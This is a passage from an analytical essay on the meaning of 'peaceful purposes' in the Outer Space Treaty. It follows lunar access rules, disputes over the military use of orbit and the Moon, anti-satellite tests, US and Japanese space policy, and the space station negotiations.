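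The Soviet Union seems to have got "installations" in exchange for giving the United States most of what it wanted on equipment. This is an inference from the texts, because the subcommittee closed its session in September without settling the matter. On 30 November Goldberg reported that its members were still working to complete an agreement, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, and Johnson announced the result on 8 December. The treaty appoints no one to decide what is "necessary", so each state judges its own equipment, and other states can object if they find out about it.

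### Visits to lunar stations

Article XII lets parties to the treaty check one another's compliance. It opens all stations, installations, equipment and space vehicles on the Moon and other celestial bodies to representatives of other parties "on a basis of reciprocity". Visitors must give reasonable advance notice so that the two sides can consult and take precautions to ensure safety and avoid disrupting the facility's normal operations.

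The United States had first proposed that these places be open "at all times". Goldberg argued that free access would assure the rest of the world that states were using the Moon only for peaceful purposes. He also relied on free access in the argument over equipment, since visitors could see whether a permitted machine was being used for something forbidden. The Soviet Union accepted the principle of access but insisted that the parties agree beforehand on the time of each visit. Goldberg replied that this implied a sort of veto. Bulgaria defended the Soviet wording, saying it recognized the technical conditions in which people on celestial bodies would have to live and work.

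Other delegations tried to protect safety without requiring the host's consent. Japan proposed that visitors take the greatest care not to disrupt a station's work. Italy wanted immediate access unless the timing would endanger the crew or the installations. In September the United States used both ideas in a new text, which dropped "at all times" and added notice, consultation and reciprocity. Article XII follows that text closely. It requires consultation but not the host's agreement, so a host can raise practical objections but has no express right to refuse.

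"Reciprocity" could have become another way to refuse visits. Goldberg was willing to include the word only on the understanding that a state could turn visitors away if they had refused its own representatives, but not merely because it had never asked to visit them. Article XII contains the word without this explanation, so a government with a lunar station could still argue that it need not admit visitors from a country that has no station to open in return.

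The September talks stalled over tracking stations on Earth. By Morozov's count, the United States had agreements with 23 countries that let it track its own spacecraft from their territory. The Soviet Union wanted any country that gave one state such facilities to give them to every other party on equal terms. Article X of the final treaty requires states only to consider such requests on an equal basis and leaves the details to agreement. Even the Soviet version would have done little to police satellites. Britain complained that it would not have required a state to tell the country observing its spacecraft what the spacecraft was for.

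The treaty has no equivalent of Article XII for satellites. Italy's proposal, read literally, would have opened to inspection all the equipment and space vessels of states active in outer space, possibly including satellites. But the Italian delegate later described it as a proposal about celestial bodies and withdrew it in favour of the American text. Article XI does apply to orbit, but it requires states to report on their activities only "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable", which leaves each government to decide how much it can say about a spy satellite. The treaty thus required neither the inspections nor the detailed declarations that American officials had resolved in 1962 to refuse.

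### The dispute over celestial bodies

Cheng holds that "peaceful" in Article IV means non-military. His main reason is that reading it as "non-aggressive" would make it redundant with Article III. He adds that if reserving the Moon for peaceful purposes ruled out only aggression, a reader could infer that aggression was allowed in orbit, where the reservation does not apply. Nobody believes that, so the reservation must rule out more than aggression.

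Defenders of the non-aggressive reading reply that a general ban would make the list of forbidden bases, tests and manoeuvres redundant too. Cheng treats the list as examples, relying on the parallel article of the Antarctic Treaty, which bans "any measures of a military nature" and introduces its own list with "such as".

But those words are missing from Article IV. The American drafters had the Antarctic text in front of them, and a defender of the non-aggressive reading can argue that governments would have copied the general ban if they had wanted one. This is the weakest point in Cheng's comparison. The omission matters less in practice than it might have, because the Soviet word "installations" made Article IV's list longer than the Antarctic one and covers much of what an army might want to build on the Moon.

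Cheng's side has a better argument in the permission for military personnel, because soldiers would hardly need express permission to do research if every non-aggressive military activity were already lawful. Critics conclude instead that allowing soldiers leaves the paragraph with little effect. Cheng answers that a person or machine counts as military because of what it is doing, whoever employs or owns it. He cites a 1924 decision by Edwin Parker, the umpire of a claims commission set up by the United States and Germany. Parker wrote that the taxis of Paris became military materials only when the city's military governor requisitioned them in September 1914 to carry troops to the front, and that they stopped being military once their owners had them back. By the same reasoning, an army's vehicle would not be military while it was doing science on the Moon.

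The analogy shows how the permission can coexist with a ban on military activity, and why such a rule is hard to enforce. A taxi looks the same whichever passengers it carries, so an observer has to watch it at work to know how it is being used.

Cheng also rejects Gore's claim that nobody can separate military from civilian activities in space. He notes that the American law that created NASA in 1958 separates them by giving civilian activities to NASA and leaving weapons development, military operations and defence to the Department of Defense. He doubts that "aggressive" is any easier to define. He also warns that the American reading could spread to agreements under which countries receive nuclear materials for "peaceful purposes" only. A government that used the materials to build a bomb could then call the bomb non-aggressive. A lawyer could reply that the same phrase may mean different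 things in different treaties, but that argument would be awkward for the United States to make.

The case for the non-aggressive reading rests mainly on Article III, which applies the Charter to celestial bodies as well as to orbit, and on the Charter itself, which permits self-defence. On this view, governments that tied their treaty so closely to the Charter would have used "peaceful" in the Charter's sense, as the opposite of threats and aggression. They then listed the defensive activities they wanted to keep off the Moon. A military activity not on the list, such as observing the Earth with a hand-held telescope, remains lawful as long as it threatens nobody.

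This reading is coherent, but it fits the 1966 negotiations poorly. The Canadian delegate said the agreed articles prohibited the use of celestial bodies for military purposes, and Australia, an American ally, supported what it called the American proposal for their "demilitarization". Goldberg also argued hard for a clause permitting rockets with a military past on the Moon. He would not have needed to if "peaceful" had meant only "non-aggressive", because such rockets would already have been lawful there. He may simply have wanted to remove all doubt, but the text and the record together make the non-military reading considerably stronger for celestial bodies.

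### The dispute over orbit

The lawyers who read "peaceful" as "non-military" on the Moon disagree about whether the treaty also bars military uses of orbit. Marko Markoff, a space lawyer who wrote about the clause in the 1960s and 1970s, held that the treaty excluded military uses from the whole of outer space. He relied on Article I, which requires states to explore and use space "for the benefit and in the interests of all countries". On this argument, a spy satellite fails the condition because it serves one country or its alliance. The preamble, as NTI reproduces it, also recognises mankind's common interest in using outer space "for peaceful purposes".

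The negotiating record seriously weakens Markoff's argument. After the working group had accepted the text that became Article I, Iran asked to add a sentence requiring states to explore and use outer space for peaceful purposes. Evidently, neither Iran nor India thought the words about common benefit were enough, and India said the treaty as a whole might permit non-peaceful uses. The preamble can help interpret a duty found elsewhere in the treaty, but it does not create one.

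Cheng reaches the opposite conclusion about orbit. General international law allowed military activity there before 1967, and the treaty prohibited only the stationing of weapons of mass destruction. He therefore agrees with the American government that reconnaissance satellites are lawful, but he thinks it distorts the word "peaceful" by applying it to them, for no legal gain. The United States did not need a special meaning of "peaceful" to defend its satellites, because Article IV does not require satellites to be peaceful.

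### Whether the meaning drifted

By Cheng's account, the treaty's peaceful-purposes clause never applied in orbit, so its meaning did not change there. Gore had stated the American interpretation of "peaceful" at the UN four years before the treaty opened for signature, so no signatory could claim to have discovered it only afterwards.

Most of this objection is correct. Later practice counts in interpretation only when the parties are applying the treaty, and a state that photographs missile sites from orbit is not applying a sentence about the Moon. Cheng also rejects the argument that other governments accepted the American definition by failing to protest. He writes that they had no reason to object to the label a state gave its lawful activities, and could dismiss it as propaganda.

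The fact that Gore made his statement publicly is weaker evidence. It shows that nobody was deceived, but one government cannot define a treaty's terms by announcing its own definition in advance. The Vienna Convention gives a term a special meaning only if the parties intended it. India, for one, clearly did not intend Gore's meaning, since it contrasted peaceful use with military bases and weapons tests in space.

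The part of the drift claim that is still true concerns political language more than treaty law. American officials changed what they meant by "peaceful" between 1958 and 1962. The General Assembly's general commitment to peaceful uses of space survived in speeches and in the name of COPUOS, but it no longer had an agreed meaning. When the two space powers wrote binding rules, they limited the clause to places where they had no military activities to give up, rather than reinterpreting it to allow their satellites.

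One binding provision, Article IX, does apply the word "peaceful" to orbit. It requires a state to consult others before an experiment that could seriously interfere with their "peaceful exploration and use of outer space". The owner of a spy satellite can invoke that duty only if the satellite counts as peaceful, so the wider meaning has some legal value there and is not quite as needless as Cheng suggests, though this matters less than whether such satellites are lawful.

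The meaning of "peaceful purposes" could still change on the Moon. Cheng warned that the American reading would do harm if governments extended it from orbit, where it changes little, to celestial bodies, where the clause binds them. France moved in that direction with its declaration on the Moon Agreement. A government that followed France could call a military radar on the Moon peaceful because it threatened nobody, but would still have to explain why the radar was not an "installation".

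## Military use of space since 1967

The Outer Space Treaty left armed forces free to use orbit for almost anything except stationing weapons of mass destruction there. They first used satellites to observe the ground and relay messages, and later relied on them to direct fighting on Earth. Several states have tested weapons that destroy satellites, and some have set up commands for war in space. Most of these governments still describe their use of space as peaceful.

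### Satellites in military service

American and Soviet forces used their early satellites to photograph missile sites, watch for launches and carry messages. Kilibarda (2015), in *The Militarization of Outer Space and the Liability Convention*, cites three American writers who in 1985 called such uses "passive" and said the United States had always considered passive uses compatible with peaceful purposes.

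The word "passive" fitted military uses of space less well after the 1991 Gulf War, when the American-led coalition relied on satellites for navigation, communications and images of the ground. According to Persoz, the use of satellites to make ordinary forces more effective dates from the 1990s. In 1999 American aircraft dropped bombs on Serbia guided by GPS, the navigation system that civilian ships also use. On the non-aggressive reading, whether that use of GPS was peaceful depended on whether the war was lawful.

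Nobody can count military satellites exactly. A 1975 convention requires states to tell the UN the "general function" of each object they launch, but governments describe spy satellites in vague terms. Armed forces also buy images and communications from companies, so a count of the satellites they own leaves out some that they use.

### Weapons against satellites

In 1968 the Soviet Union began testing satellites designed to destroy other satellites. In 1985 an American pilot fired a missile that destroyed an old American satellite. China (2007), the United States (2008), India (2019) and Russia (2021) have each since destroyed one of their own satellites with a missile launched from the Earth's surface.

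China's target was an ageing weather satellite. Other governments condemned the test as dangerous and contrary to the spirit of co-operation, but Kilibarda finds that they rarely objected on legal grounds. A spokesperson for the British prime minister said the government was worried about debris but did not believe China had broken international law. Kilibarda suggests that either no rule forbade such tests or governments did not want to give up a possible future advantage. Their reluctance to object on legal grounds is evidence of what they thought the law was only if the first explanation is right.

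American officials called Russia's anti-satellite tests of 2020 "irresponsible", and Grunert (2021) notes in *The “Peaceful Use” of Outer Space?* that space law did not prohibit them. In April 2022 the United States promised to stop destructive tests of missiles against satellites. That December the General Assembly called on all states to make the same promise, by 155 votes to 9. Russia and China voted against, and India abstained.

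The promise, which is not legally binding, rules out an activity whatever its purpose, so a state that blows up its own satellite breaks it even if it is only practising self-defence. Its supporters could agree on it without settling what "peaceful" means.

### Space as a domain of war

In 2001 an American commission under Donald Rumsfeld warned of a "Space Pearl Harbor", a surprise attack on the satellites that American forces depended on. American military doctrine the following year left open the option of denying an adversary freedom of action in space. Persoz interprets China's 2007 anti-satellite test as a response to this policy, while Kilibarda reports a claim that China was responding to American missile-defence plans.

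Russia put its space troops into a new service, the Aerospace Forces, in 2015. NATO recognised space as an "operational domain" in 2019, as Wiggins notes. The United States revived its Space Command in August of that year and created the Space Force in December. In 2021 NATO's leaders accepted that an attack in space could trigger the alliance's commitment to collective defence. China created a separate Aerospace Force in 2024.

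France published a strategy in 2019 that envisaged lasers and small patrol satellites to protect its spacecraft. Florence Parly, the armed forces minister, said France would use them against "those who come too close", and called this self-defence. Persoz objects that a spy satellite's approach is unfriendly but not an armed attack, which the UN Charter requires before a state may defend itself by force.

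Her objection matters because the non-aggressive reading relies on the Charter to determine which military activities are peaceful. If governments adopt a broader idea of self-defence, more military activity in space counts as "peaceful" without anyone redefining the word.

### "Peaceful purposes" in American policy

American presidents kept the phrase "peaceful purposes" and wrote into their space policies what it covers. Grunert, a US Air Force lawyer writing in a personal capacity, quotes four of these policies:

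| Policy | Activities described as consistent with peaceful purposes |
|---|---|
| Carter, 1978 | "military and intelligence-related activities in pursuit of national security and other goals" |
| George W. Bush, 2006 | "U.S. defense and intelligence-related activities in pursuit of national interests" |
| Obama, 2010 | "national and homeland security activities" |
| Trump, 2020 | "national security activities, including for the exercise of the inherent right of self-defense" |

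Under Carter's policy, "peaceful purposes" already covered everything that American military satellites were doing. Bush's policy referred to "national interests", which could include commercial interests as well as security. Obama's policy started from the right of all nations to use space for peaceful purposes, so by its logic Russian and Chinese military satellites could be peaceful too. Persoz notes that policies since Reagan's had also reserved a right of self-defence. Trump's 2020 policy presented that right as consistent with peaceful purposes, so the phrase now includes some uses of force.

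Grunert concludes that the United States defines "peaceful" too broadly for the word to meaningfully constrain its activity. Persoz argues that governments still need to call their space activities peaceful, and that this is the best proof the principle still influences them. That influence must be weak for the United States, which gives up little by using a word it has defined so broadly.

The Trump administration's executive order of 18 December 2025, *Ensuring American Space Superiority*, does not use the phrase "peaceful purposes". The order does not revoke the 2020 policy and overrides earlier directives only where they conflict with its terms, so the 2020 definition probably still stands. A memorandum of August 2026, summarised in the National Law Review's *Trump Administration Issues National Space Transportation Policy*, covers launch and re-entry and replaces only a 2013 transport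 policy.

### Russia, China, India and the UN talks

Russia and China accept military satellites but say they want to keep weapons out of orbit. In 2008 they proposed a treaty to the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, and revised it in 2014. Their draft would ban placing weapons in space and using or threatening force against space objects, but would preserve the right of self-defence.

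Before the draft appeared, more than fifty states met informally and tried to clarify what "peaceful" meant. According to the records that Persoz cites, it meant a ban on weapons in space but not on military uses, which included "appropriate defence activities in pursuit of national security and other goals". Carter's 1978 policy also contains the phrase "in pursuit of national security and other goals".

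This position falls between the non-military and non-aggressive readings. An air force's camera in orbit would count as peaceful, but a gun would not, even if it were meant only for self-defence. The position also suits its sponsors, because a ban on placing weapons in space would let them keep the ground-launched missiles that both have tested.

India still uses the phrase "peaceful purposes", but its conduct no longer fits the non-military reading it favoured in 1966. In 2014 it joined Brazil, Russia, China and South Africa in declaring that the use of space "shall be for peaceful purposes". The five governments also welcomed the Russian-Chinese draft and called for negotiations on an arms race in space. After India tested an anti-satellite weapon in 2019, its foreign ministry said that India had always maintained that space must be used only for peaceful purposes, and that it opposed putting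 weapons there.

Few governments now seem to object to military satellites as such, and the remaining objections are mainly to weapons in orbit. Persoz finds that by 1964 ten delegations had called for a binding peaceful-purposes rule for all of outer space, one of them on behalf of the Non-Aligned Movement, which added 47 countries. But she finds that delegations in later sessions of the Conference on Disarmament defined "peaceful" as "non-aggressive". Even Japan, long a supporter of the stricter reading, relaxed its policy in 2008.

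The UN still divides the subject between COPUOS and the disarmament bodies, as American diplomats wanted in 1958, and states disagree about how far COPUOS may discuss military uses. A working group on responsible behaviour in space, which Britain had proposed, met in 2022 and finished in 2023 without agreeing on a report. Persoz notes that the chair's summary of the group's discussion of existing law mentions the UN Charter's ban on force but never uses the word "peaceful". A new group, on preventing an arms race in space, began work in 2025 and is due to continue until 2028.

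### Agreement or tolerance

The evidence that states agree is strongest for unarmed military satellites. States have flown them openly for decades, former critics such as India now fly their own, and participants in the talks before the 2008 draft described military uses as compatible with peaceful purposes. It would be hard to argue today that a state breaks international law merely by operating a spy satellite.

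But states accepted the satellites without agreeing on a definition. The participants in those talks excluded weapons from peaceful use, whereas the American definition lets a state keep weapons in orbit for self-defence. The talks were also preparing a new treaty, and a government may accept a definition for that purpose without reading an older treaty the same way. The two sides agree that a camera is peaceful but disagree about weapons, and this disagreement will matter more if states start to put weapons in orbit.

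Lawyers also disagree about whether any binding rule requires peaceful use of orbit. Grunert says that no general rule of international law limits space to peaceful purposes. If that is right, this practice shows only that states use a freedom the treaty left them. Blount, writing in the notes by Cesari and colleagues, regards peaceful use as a customary rule and a test of whether any space activity is lawful. In that case the practice helps determine what the rule means, though Blount thinks its meaning is still contested.

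The security dilemma that Persoz describes is a reason to doubt that states adopted the wider reading of "peaceful purposes" out of conviction. It probably explains some of the Russian and Chinese change, but it does not show that either government privately thinks the activity is unlawful.

Wiggins expects state practice to eventually make offensive uses of space acceptable. She cites accusations that states have already jammed one another's satellite signals, such as complaints by Norway and Finland that Russia disrupted GPS during NATO exercises in 2018. Her prediction is plausible, but the 2022 vote on missile tests shows that governments can also take public positions that narrow what they accept.

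There has been no military practice on the Moon, so the wider reading of "peaceful" has little support there beyond statements. Persoz notes that in 1966 France described the rules for celestial bodies as a "prohibition of militarization". She infers from France's 1980 declaration on the Moon Agreement that "peaceful" still commonly meant "non-military" even then, since otherwise France would not have needed to make the declaration.

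### What the wider reading made possible

The best case for the wider reading is that spy satellites made arms control easier. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences and an interim agreement limiting launchers for long-range missiles. Each government used its own "national technical means", a phrase that covered satellites without naming them, to verify the other's compliance. Each promised not to interfere with the other's means and not to impede verification by deliberately hiding weapons.

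The limits could be checked this way because missile silos and submarines under construction are large enough to see from orbit. Neither country had to admit inspectors, which the Soviet Union had long resisted doing. Persoz adds that satellites gave each side about half an hour's warning of a nuclear attack and reduced uncertainty about the other's forces, so states without space programmes may have felt less need for a total ban on military uses. In October 1978 Carter publicly acknowledged that the United States had photographic reconnaissance satellites and said that they helped stabilise world affairs.

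This is strong evidence against a clause that would have banned all military satellites. If the UN had adopted and enforced the ban on intelligence satellites that the Soviet Union proposed in 1962, the 1972 agreements would have been much harder to verify.

It is weaker evidence for defining "peaceful" as "non-aggressive". The 1972 agreements protected the satellites through a specific provision on verification, not a general definition of peaceful use. Governments could have permitted observation satellites by name while banning weapons in orbit. The missile-defence treaty partly did this by protecting satellites used for verification and banning the development, testing and deployment of space-based missile defences. That ban was partly a feature test, and it applied even if the owner's purpose was defensive.

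The legal protection did not last. The United States left the missile-defence treaty in 2002. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had a similar clause on national technical means, but it expired in February 2026.

### The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit

No state is known to have stationed a nuclear weapon in orbit, so the treaty's ban on weapons of mass destruction appears to have held for nearly sixty years. The first challenge to the ban was a system the Soviet Union developed in the 1960s to send a nuclear warhead into orbit and bring it down on a target before it completed a full orbit. In November 1967 Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, said that the system would not break the treaty, partly because the warhead would not complete an orbit.

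That was a narrow interpretation of the ban, but the treaty's wording allows it. Kilibarda points out that "place", "install" and "station" all suggest some permanence, and that the treaty's versions in other languages are no broader. The treaty prohibits placing such weapons in space, so a state can also develop one on the ground without violating Article IV.

This last gap became important in February 2024, when American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites but had not deployed it. President Vladimir Putin denied that Russia intended to put nuclear weapons in space and said that it opposed doing so.

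On 24 April 2024 the United States and Japan asked the UN Security Council to reaffirm the ban and to call on states not to develop nuclear weapons designed for orbit. Thirteen of the fifteen members voted in favour and China abstained, but Russia vetoed the resolution. Russia argued that the council should oppose all weapons in space, but its own draft to that effect won only seven votes in May.

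The veto blocked a call that went further than Article IV, but Russia is still bound by the treaty. Russia issued a denial instead of claiming a right to put a nuclear weapon in orbit, which suggests that the ban still has political force. But other states have no right to inspect a satellite before launch, so they would have to rely on intelligence to detect a violation. The Trump administration still treats the possibility as serious, and its 2025 order calls for a plan to detect and counter nuclear weapons in space.

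### Interceptors in orbit

Golden Dome, the American missile-defence programme that President Trump announced in 2025, is likely to test the dispute over other weapons because it includes space-based interceptors. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) describes these as satellites that would ram ballistic missiles while the missiles' engines are still burning.

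Such interceptors would not be weapons of mass destruction, so Article IV would not ban them from orbit. They would be peaceful under the American definition, as a means of self-defence, but forbidden under the Russian-Chinese draft. Kilibarda argues that missile defence may be legitimate self-defence under the Charter, but that a system meant to remove other states' ability to retaliate would conflict with the treaty's requirement that states use space for the benefit of all countries. His argument relies heavily on that general wording, which has not stopped any military programme so far.

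The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that Congress provided $5.6 billion for Golden Dome's orbital interceptors in July 2025 and that twelve contractors had passed ground tests by August 2026. Flight tests are due to begin in 2027. The Space Force wants to show in 2029 that the system can destroy a missile in flight and could start buying interceptors in 2030, according to ExecutiveGov's *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors*.

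The Golden Dome constellation does not yet exist (Scoles 2026, *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*). *US Space Force wants space-based missile interceptors for Golden Dome* reports that critics think stopping even ten missiles could take tens of thousands of satellites.

Cost, rather than law, may stop Golden Dome. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a comprehensive system would cost $1.2 trillion over twenty years, while the general in charge estimates $185 billion over ten years for his own design. A former defence official doubts that the programme will outlast Trump's presidency (Waterman, 2026, *Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency*). In November 2026 the programme's deputy director said that work was continuing with money already committed (DefenseScoop, 2026, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy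 director argues*).

### The Moon

No state has built a military base on the Moon or is known to have tested a weapon there. This is limited evidence of the treaty's success, because states have had little opportunity to do either. Twelve American astronauts walked on the Moon between 1969 and 1972, each crew staying at most a few days, and nobody has been back since. The US Army studied a lunar base in 1959, eight years before the treaty, but the government never built it. No state has used the right to visit another state's lunar station, because there are no stations to visit.

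That may soon change. Trump's 2025 order calls for Americans to return to the Moon by 2028 and, by 2030, for the first parts of a permanent outpost and a nuclear reactor ready to launch to the lunar surface. A reactor is not a nuclear weapon, and the treaty permits equipment necessary for peaceful exploration. The order also tells officials to counter threats to American interests as far out as cislunar space, the region between the Earth and the Moon. They could do so from orbit without breaking the rules for celestial bodies, but a sensor on the lunar surface that tracked rival spacecraft for the Space Force would be harder to justify under those rules.

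Suppose a civilian company extracted water from lunar ice and sold it as rocket fuel for military satellites. In the notes by Cesari and colleagues, Salmeri accepts that a literal reading of Article IV might allow this, because water removed from the ground is no longer part of a celestial body. But he argues that the article's purpose should limit such materials to peaceful use, and that armed forces may support civilian mining but not run mines themselves. The limit to peaceful use would forbid the sale if "peaceful" means "non-military", but would permit it if governments applied the American definition on the Moon.

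## Japan and the space station: stricter promises that were relaxed

Japan held its space programme to a stricter rule than the Outer Space Treaty required. From 1969 it limited everything it launched to peaceful purposes, and it took "peaceful" to mean non-military in orbit as well as on the Moon. Over the next four decades it relaxed the rule in stages, and each time officials explained why the new activity was compatible with the old promise. In the 1980s Japan also joined Canada and several European countries in an American space station that they expected to be civilian. The partners' dispute with Washington over military use ended in an agreement that kept the word "peaceful" and let each partner decide what counted as peaceful use of the parts it provided.

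### The 1969 resolution

Japan's rule for space followed its rule for atomic energy. In April 1968 a committee of the House of Representatives, the lower house of Japan's parliament (the Diet), called for a basic law on space modelled on the Atomic Energy Basic Act of 1955, which limits nuclear research and use to peaceful purposes. Japan passed no such law for forty years. As a stopgap, the House passed a resolution on 9 May 1969 limiting the development and use of space objects and their launch rockets to peaceful purposes. Its sponsor, a Socialist named Ishikawa, explained that "peaceful" meant non-military. His explanation became the basis of the official interpretation, according to the Cabinet Office's *宇宙外交・安全保障等の現状、課題及び今後の検討の方向（案）* (2012), a paper on space diplomacy and security.

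A Diet resolution does not normally bind the government legally. But members also amended the bill that created the National Space Development Agency (NASDA) so that it confined the agency to peaceful purposes, and officials read the phrase the same way as in the resolution. When NASDA and two research bodies merged in 2003 to form JAXA, the present space agency, the new statute kept both the limit and its meaning. NTI's *Japan's Space Law Revision* notes that, in practice, the resolution kept the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's armed forces, from directly controlling any satellites.

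Japan stands out more for applying a non-military reading of "peaceful" to its own space programme than for holding that reading. Wilson (2020), an analyst at the American non-profit Aerospace Corporation, calls the interpretation unique among the treaty's parties, but India also understood "peaceful" as non-military in 1966.

### The general-use doctrine

The rule caused little difficulty until the armed forces wanted to use satellites that civilians already used. In 1983 they asked to communicate with troops on the remote island of Iwo Jima through CS-2, a satellite that NASDA had launched and the public telephone corporation used. Members of the Diet questioned whether a non-military programme could serve soldiers. The government replied that telephone law required the corporation to serve everyone without discrimination, so it could not refuse only the armed forces.

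This was a modest argument, because it treated soldiers as telephone customers and did not change the meaning of "peaceful". It could not cover the next request, in 1985, when the Maritime Self-Defense Force wanted to receive information through Fleetsat while training with US forces, because Fleetsat was an American military communications satellite and not a public service.

On 6 February 1985 Koichi Kato, the head of the Defense Agency, presented a new government view to the lower house's budget committee. Under this view, the 1969 resolution barred the armed forces from using satellites directly to kill or destroy. It restricted other uses only until they had become general, so the forces could use satellites already in general use and satellites with similar functions. Fleetsat qualified because it relayed signals as the civilian INTELSAT and INMARSAT satellites did.

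Japan's Cabinet Office traces this general-use doctrine to an argument by Yasuhiro Nakasone, the prime minister in 1985. He had said that Japan's armed forces could have nuclear-powered submarines if nuclear engines became common in merchant ships.

Hashimoto's *Japanese Space Security Policy and Utilization*, a paper published by the defence ministry's research institute, makes the best case for the doctrine. An international telephone call may travel by undersea cable or by satellite, so it would be hard to keep only soldiers' calls off the satellite. It would also be pointless to forbid the armed forces to use weather data that everyone else relies on.

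Both examples involve services that soldiers share with the public, and neither would justify using a satellite built for a foreign navy. To justify that, the government needed the words about similar functions. With those words, it moved from the 1969 test, which depended on a satellite's user and purpose, to a 1985 test that compared what the satellite did with what civilian satellites did. As civilian satellites improved, the armed forces could do more without anyone having to relax the rule again.

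*Transformation of Japanese Space Policy*, a critical history, calls the doctrine an excuse for violating the principle of peaceful use. The government's 1985 statement gives this criticism some support. Pacific Forum (2020) reports that the government explained "peaceful" as non-military that year, but in the statement the government attributed that meaning to earlier Diet debates and then gave its own, looser understanding. It also conceded that only the Diet can interpret its resolutions authoritatively, but later governments still relied on the 1985 view.

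The doctrine still limited the armed forces. Hashimoto points out that some other countries had military satellites far better than civilian ones, while Japan's forces could use only functions common in society. They mostly bought images on the market. The government bought American Landsat images starting in 1984 and French SPOT images starting in 1987, and Wilson lists the Defense Agency among the users.

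### INTELSAT and INMARSAT

The civilian satellites that Japan used as its standard also carried military traffic. INTELSAT, an international organisation, provided telecommunications worldwide, and INMARSAT served ships. Gantt (2003), in *The Concept of "Peaceful Purposes"/ "Peaceful Uses" in the Exploration and Use*, explains that INTELSAT's agreement, in force from 1973, excluded "military purposes" only from a lower-priority category of "specialized" services. Governments could send military messages over its main public service, where in practice nobody could tell them from private calls. INMARSAT's convention had stricter wording, which required the organisation to "act exclusively for peaceful purposes", but navies could still use much the same service as merchant fleets. Gantt suggests that naval use fits the non-aggressive reading of "peaceful", but this is weak evidence for that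 reading, because a navy that makes calls over a public system may simply be a customer, like the soldiers on Iwo Jima.

### The 1998 missile launch

In August 1998 North Korea launched a Taepodong missile that flew over Japan, and Japan failed to detect signs of the launch. On 22 December the Japanese cabinet decided to introduce information-gathering satellites by about fiscal 2002. Their main purpose was to collect information for diplomacy, defence and crisis management, including the response to large disasters.

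These satellites were harder to reconcile with the resolution than a shared telephone line. The government extended the general-use doctrine to them, although it could not yet show that satellites of this kind were in general use. It argued that many satellites with similar functions were planned, including American commercial ones, and that these would probably be widely used by the time Japan's were working.

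The forecast seems to have been right. Japan launched the first two satellites in March 2003, and Wilson reports that their imaging was no sharper than what companies were selling. The government also put the Cabinet Secretariat in charge of them, so the armed forces did not own them. These two limits preserved part of the 1969 promise, but a civilian office was now running spy satellites partly for defence.

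Three days after the satellite decision, the government needed another argument to justify joining American research on ship-based missile defence. The general-use doctrine did not cover missile defence, which civilians do not use. The chief cabinet secretary argued that the system agreed with the spirit of the resolution because it was purely defensive and the only means of protecting people's lives and property from ballistic missiles. His argument was close to the non-aggressive reading that the Diet adopted a decade later, but narrower because it required that there be no alternative.

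The missile launch explains the timing of these decisions better than their content, because it gave supporters of an existing plan a chance to advance it. Wilson notes that Japanese companies had sketched out reconnaissance satellites by the 1990s and that a defence advisory panel had recommended a system in 1993.

### The 2008 Basic Space Law

In June 2006, the business federation Keidanren attacked the 1969 resolution as an obstacle to security. According to Tansa's *Buying Policy*, Keidanren also complained that the general-use doctrine, which had loosened the rule in 1985, had constrained the satellite launched in 2003.

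The Space Review attributes the law that followed to two more shocks, North Korea's missile launches in July 2006 and China's anti-satellite test in January 2007. The ruling parties introduced a bill in June 2007, which is consistent with that account, but the earlier steps suggest that the shocks sped up a change already under way.

The Diet passed the Basic Space Law in May 2008 with support from the largest opposition party. Article 2, headed "Peaceful Use of Outer Space", requires Japan to follow its treaties and "the pacifist principles of the Constitution of Japan" (*宇宙基本法*, 2008, translated by Japanese Law Translation). Article 3 requires space activities to contribute to Japan's security. Neither article contains the word "non-military" or "non-aggressive", so the new meaning of "peaceful" must come from the reference to security and what the bill's supporters said.

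On 9 May 2008, thirty-nine years after the resolution, Takeo Kawamura, one of the bill's leading supporters, told a committee of the lower house that the bill would allow the use of space for defence. He said this use would be limited by Japan's "exclusively defence-oriented" policy, under which the country uses force only in response to an attack. The legal scholar Aoki (2010) lists the change from "non-military" to "non-aggressive" among the bill's primary purposes.

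Hashimoto defends the change with the usual argument that the UN Charter's right of self-defence applies in orbit as it does on land. Sunao Tsuboi, a leader of the confederation of atomic-bomb survivors, objected in Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Basic Space Law stirs concern over expanded military use* that "nonaggression" was vague and that self-defence was hard to separate from aggression. He identified a real weakness in the new standard. But the procedure is easier to defend than those of 1985 and 1998, because the Diet openly voted to change the rule instead of leaving officials to reinterpret it.

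JAXA's statute kept the old limit until July 2012, when an amendment brought its purpose clause into line with the 2008 law. Japan's Cabinet Office said the change was for consistency and that JAXA would stay within the defence-oriented policy. The amendment also let ministers ask JAXA to act when they saw a particular need to maintain international peace and security.

A Japanese official told Wilson that this amendment was the most important development in the country's move towards military use of space. That is plausible, since most of the government's space expertise was in JAXA, which could now work with the defence ministry. JAXA's plan for 2018 to 2024 put national security and a safe society above scientific research and exploration.

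### The space station and its self-judging clause

The Outer Space Treaty in effect leaves each state to judge whether its own activities are peaceful. The space station partners made this an explicit rule.

President Reagan ordered NASA in January 1984 to develop a permanently crewed station within a decade and invited allies to take part. Canada, Japan and several members of the European Space Agency joined, and their governments won support at home by presenting the station as a civil project. But NASA never promised to keep the American military out, according to *Military Use of the International Space Station*, a McGill University thesis that Spradling wrote as the negotiations ended. In March 1984 NASA's administrator, James Beggs, told the secretary of state that nobody contemplated any military use, but that any paying customer, including the Department of Defense, could use the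 station "for peaceful purposes". He said the partners understood and accepted this.

The disagreement stayed hidden for almost three years. The Pentagon had opposed the station because it feared losing money for the space shuttle, and NASA officials repeatedly told Congress that the Pentagon had no interest in the station. Each partner could therefore interpret "peaceful" as it liked.

In December 1986 the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, announced that the Pentagon wanted to use the station for military research. The partners suspected this meant research for the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for a largely space-based missile defence. Spying was a lesser worry, because the station's planned orbit would not have passed within sight of the Soviet Union. In a March 1988 report to Congress, the Pentagon said it planned no weapons tests but kept open the option of some "test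 and development activities" for strategic defence.

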